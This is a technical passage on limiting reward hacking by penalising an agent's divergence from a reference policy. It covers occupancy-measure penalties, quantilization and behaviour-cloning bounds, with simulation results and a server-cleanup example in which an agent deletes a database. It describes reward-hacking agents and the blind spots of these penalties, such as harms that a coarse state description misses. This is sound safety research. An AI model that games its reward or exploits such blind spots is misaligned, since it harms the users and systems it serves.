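The original disk example fails the condition on r if the true reward is the share of the disk freed, minus 100 if the database is lost. The reference deletes the database 1% of the time, which makes the correlation between space freed and true reward about −0.46, so the theorem doesn't apply. The correlation becomes positive only if the reference deletes the database less than about once in 3,000 choices. A penalty on occupancy measures therefore still needs a reference that rarely causes the harm in question.

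### Results in five simulations

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea in five settings where optimizing a plausible reward leads to bad results. In a traffic simulation, the reward is average speed, and an unrestrained agent blocks the on-ramps to keep highway traffic moving freely. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. In an epidemic simulation, the reward omits the political damage that restrictions cause. In a small grid world, a robot that should water tomatoes gets extra reward for standing where all of them appear to be watered. The fifth setting is ordinary chatbot training, with a small reward model as the flawed reward and a larger one as the true reward.

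Nobody can calculate occupancy measures exactly in such environments, so the researchers trained a second network to distinguish the agent's states and actions from the reference's. Its output estimates the logarithm of d_π/d_ρ. The training algorithm subtracts a penalty based on that estimate from the agent's reward, updates the agent, then retrains the second network on new runs.

The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, using the best penalty strength for each method. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands:

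| Policy | Traffic | Epidemic | Glucose | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| KL on states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
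| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

The clearest result is for glucose, where an agent can give slightly less insulin than the reference at every step, so that its actions stay close to the reference's while the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. The action-level penalties brought no improvement over the reference, but the occupancy penalties brought most of the improvement that came from training on the true reward. In traffic the occupancy penalties have only a small advantage, and in the epidemic every method falls far short of what is possible with the true reward. For chatbots the two kinds of penalty are equivalent, and chi-squared did slightly better than KL (16.94 compared with 16.81).

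Occupancy penalties were less reliable in the traffic simulation when they compared only states, without actions. The chi-squared version scored −2.18, barely better than the reference, and the KL version's results varied widely. The researchers also picked the best penalty strength using the true reward, which a developer wouldn't have. But occupancy penalties worked over a wider range of strengths, so a developer who had to guess would probably still do better with them.

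Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that a very broad class of action-level penalties can't guarantee a true reward at least as high as the reference's. In a server version of their counterexample, nightly backups are on at the start of nearly every run. The reference switches them off with probability 0.001 per step, the optimized agent does so with probability 0.002, and nobody switches them back on. If runs average 1,000 steps, the backups are off for half of the reference's time and two thirds of the agent's, yet while they are on, the policies differ by only about 0.0004 nats per step.

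The example depends on averaging the penalty over the run. If runs were ten times as long and both switching rates a tenth as high, the backups would be off for the same shares of time, but the average divergence would be a tenth as large, while the total would stay at about 0.13 nats. Cohen and colleagues recommend monitoring total divergence, and a limit on it would avoid this particular problem.

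### What counts as a state for a language-model agent

None of these simulations involves a language model that uses tools. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two kinds of penalty to differ for such agents, but whether they do depends on how an engineer defines the state. If the state is the complete history, only one sequence of actions leads to each state. They prove that the KL divergence between occupancy measures then equals the discounted sum of the action-level divergences. Their proof covers a chatbot adding tokens to its own text. Tool replies don't change the result as long as the history includes them, because their probabilities cancel, as in the chain rule.

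If an agent's harness passes on the full history, KL on occupancy measures is therefore the same as the usual token-level KL penalty. Chi-squared divergence over complete histories differs from that penalty, but it compounds much as the factor does for a quantilizer that selects at every step. If 1 + χ² is 1.01 at each of 1,000 independent steps, it is about 21,000 for the whole run.

The method helps only if engineers define a coarser state that different histories can share, such as a list of which files exist, which services are running and who has access. Two agents that type `du -sh *` and `du -hs *` would then reach the same state. But the penalty can only detect harms that change something the state includes. A list of file names would miss a database that the agent had overwritten with zeros, and a snapshot of the server would miss an email that had already been sent.

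Estimating the reference's occupancy measure is also difficult, because the reference has to act in the same environment. A web-text prior that loses track of its task after ten turns would spend most of a long run in states that no competent administrator visits, so staying close to it would mean staying close to those states. Rare states also take many runs to measure. With 10,000 runs of the reference, an engineer can't reliably distinguish a state reached once in 100,000 runs from one that is never reached, although the chi-squared divergence is finite in the first case and infinite in the second. Repeated runs are even harder with outside services, because other people change them between runs and nobody can reset them.

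Gill and colleagues' work suggests that coarse states could still be informative. They ran three language models repeatedly on the same tasks in τ²-Bench, BFCL V3 and the medical-agent test AgentClinic, and kept the tasks that had both successes and failures. They used a text encoder to turn each action and observation into a vector, then clustered similar steps into shared states. One of their simplest classifiers used only how often a run visited each state, ignoring the order. These counts are very nearly an occupancy measure.

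Given a random successful run and a random failed run of the same task, that classifier ranked the successful one higher 69% to 92% of the time, depending on the benchmark and model. Adding information about pairs of consecutive states usually made little difference. The researchers used the states to predict success, not to hold an agent near a reference, but their method addresses the problem of wording quite directly. It uses only the agent's actions and the tools' replies, so it wouldn't detect that a cleanup script had deleted a backup if the script printed nothing.

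### Quantilizing a whole policy

*Computing an exact quantilal policy* (Kosoy, 2018) completes a version of quantilization that also compares states over a whole run. The environment has a finite number of states with known transition probabilities, and the reference is a complete policy, such as the user's. The agent's reward R omits an unknown penalty that depends on the state, and the agent is given only a limit η on the penalty's average under the reference. It chooses the policy with the best guaranteed result across all penalties within that limit.

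The worst possible penalty falls entirely on the state whose share of time the agent has increased most relative to the reference. The problem therefore becomes

maximize E[R] − η · maxₛ d_π(s)/d_ρ(s)

where d now counts only states. The second factor is the largest ratio between the two occupancy measures. This is the quantity that an ordinary quantilizer caps at 1/q, applied to time spent in states instead of probabilities of actions. It also keeps the length of the run from entering the bound as an exponent.

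In the disk example, suppose the reference leaves the disk full 85% of the time, frees space by deleting build files 14% of the time, and frees it by deleting the database 1% of the time, with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. Assume for simplicity that the agent can choose any probabilities for these outcomes. For η between 0.005 and 0.08, it multiplies the probabilities of the two rewarded outcomes by 6.7, as a quantilizer with q = 0.15 would. Above 0.08, it copies the reference. If losing the database is a hidden loss of 100, the reference's average hidden loss is 1, so η is far above 0.08 and the agent copies the reference. The designer has to know η, but doesn't need to guess a suitable q.

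Kosoy proves that an exact solution can be computed in time polynomial in the size of the problem when future rewards are discounted at a constant rate. The best policy can depend on the current state alone, though it may have to choose actions at random. But the problem's size includes the number of states, and a server described by 1,000 yes-or-no facts has about 10^301 of them. The agent also has to know in advance how each action changes the state, which no one knows for an unfamiliar tool.

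Another of Kosoy's proposals selects over short stretches of the user's policy. After each stretch it returns to the user, who estimates the chances of success and of imminent failure. Suppose the user would have a 0.1% chance of failing within the next stretch, where failure includes anything that corrupts the estimates. With q = 0.1, the agent's chance of failing is at most 1%. If the user correctly gives an equally low estimate each time, the total risk over 50 stretches is at most 50%. That is still far too high for a production server, but the bound grows linearly with the number of stretches, not exponentially.

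Irreversible mistakes, which Kosoy calls traps, need separate treatment because the agent can't learn from them by trial and error. *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* explains that most guarantees for reinforcement learners assume either that there are no traps or that the learner can start again. A container that resets after every attempt satisfies the second assumption, but a live database doesn't. In one of Kosoy's methods, the agent can hand any decision to a person who shares its set of actions. Otherwise, it takes only actions that it is fairly confident the person could take in the same state. It hands over fewer decisions as it learns.

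The guarantee assumes that the person avoids traps and at least sometimes takes the best action. An experienced administrator might meet that assumption on a familiar server, but a model's average over everyone who has written about deleting files almost certainly doesn't.

### When imitation holds up over long runs

A common objection to any reference trained by imitation is that its mistakes should accumulate. One odd command takes the model to a situation absent from its training data, where it makes more mistakes. In the classic analysis, the imitator's expected shortfall in reward can grow in proportion to the product of the error rate per step, the number of steps H, and the range R of a run's total reward. If every step can earn up to one point, R equals H, so the shortfall can grow with H².

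Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that this is often too pessimistic. They study imitators trained with the logarithmic loss, the standard loss for language models. Summed over a run, it is the negative log-likelihood of all the expert's actions, so training fits the distribution of complete runs and not just the error rate at a typical step. For an expert that always acts the same way in the same situation, the expected shortfall is at most proportional to

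R · log|Π| / n

where n is the number of recorded runs and |Π| is the number of policies that the learner considers. The horizon H doesn't appear. If every step can earn a point, the shortfall grows in proportion to H instead of H².

This depends on several assumptions:

- The expert's policy is among those that the learner considers.
- The same parameters serve every step. With a separate policy for each step, the factor H returns.
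- The range of a run's total reward stays fixed as runs get longer.
- The recordings come from the expert acting in the same environment.

Foster and colleagues checked the prediction by imitating trained agents on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, with runs of different lengths. The shortfall didn't grow with longer runs, and in the Atari game it shrank slightly. Length also made little difference in simplified text-generation experiments, though those results were less clear.

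If experts sometimes act differently in the same situation, as administrators surely do, and every step can earn a point, growth with H² is unavoidable in general. The growth falls back to H under a condition similar to recoverability. A wrong action is recoverable if an expert who takes over after it can make up most of the loss. Deleting the wrong log file may be recoverable in this sense, but deleting a database without a backup is not.

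Fine-tuning on agent trajectories fits these assumptions fairly well, since it uses the logarithmic loss, one set of parameters and complete runs. Pretraining on tutorials doesn't, because a tutorial isn't a recording of an expert responding to this server. Even recordings of real administrators could violate the first assumption if the administrators acted on a phone call that isn't in the model's input.

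When the expert is consistent, even selection at every step is safer than its worst-case factor suggests. Suppose at most 1% of the reference's runs contain any departure from the expert's choices. Then at most 10% of a 0.1-quantilizer's runs contain one, whether it selects among complete runs or at every step, and however long the runs are. This holds for selection at every step because the agent matches the expert until it first departs, and selection makes that first departure at most 10 times as likely. After a departure, selecting at every step can keep raising the probability of further harmful actions, while selecting among complete runs keeps every run within 10 times its probability under the reference. With either method, the 10% could include every run that deletes the database, because the bound doesn't limit how much damage a departure does.
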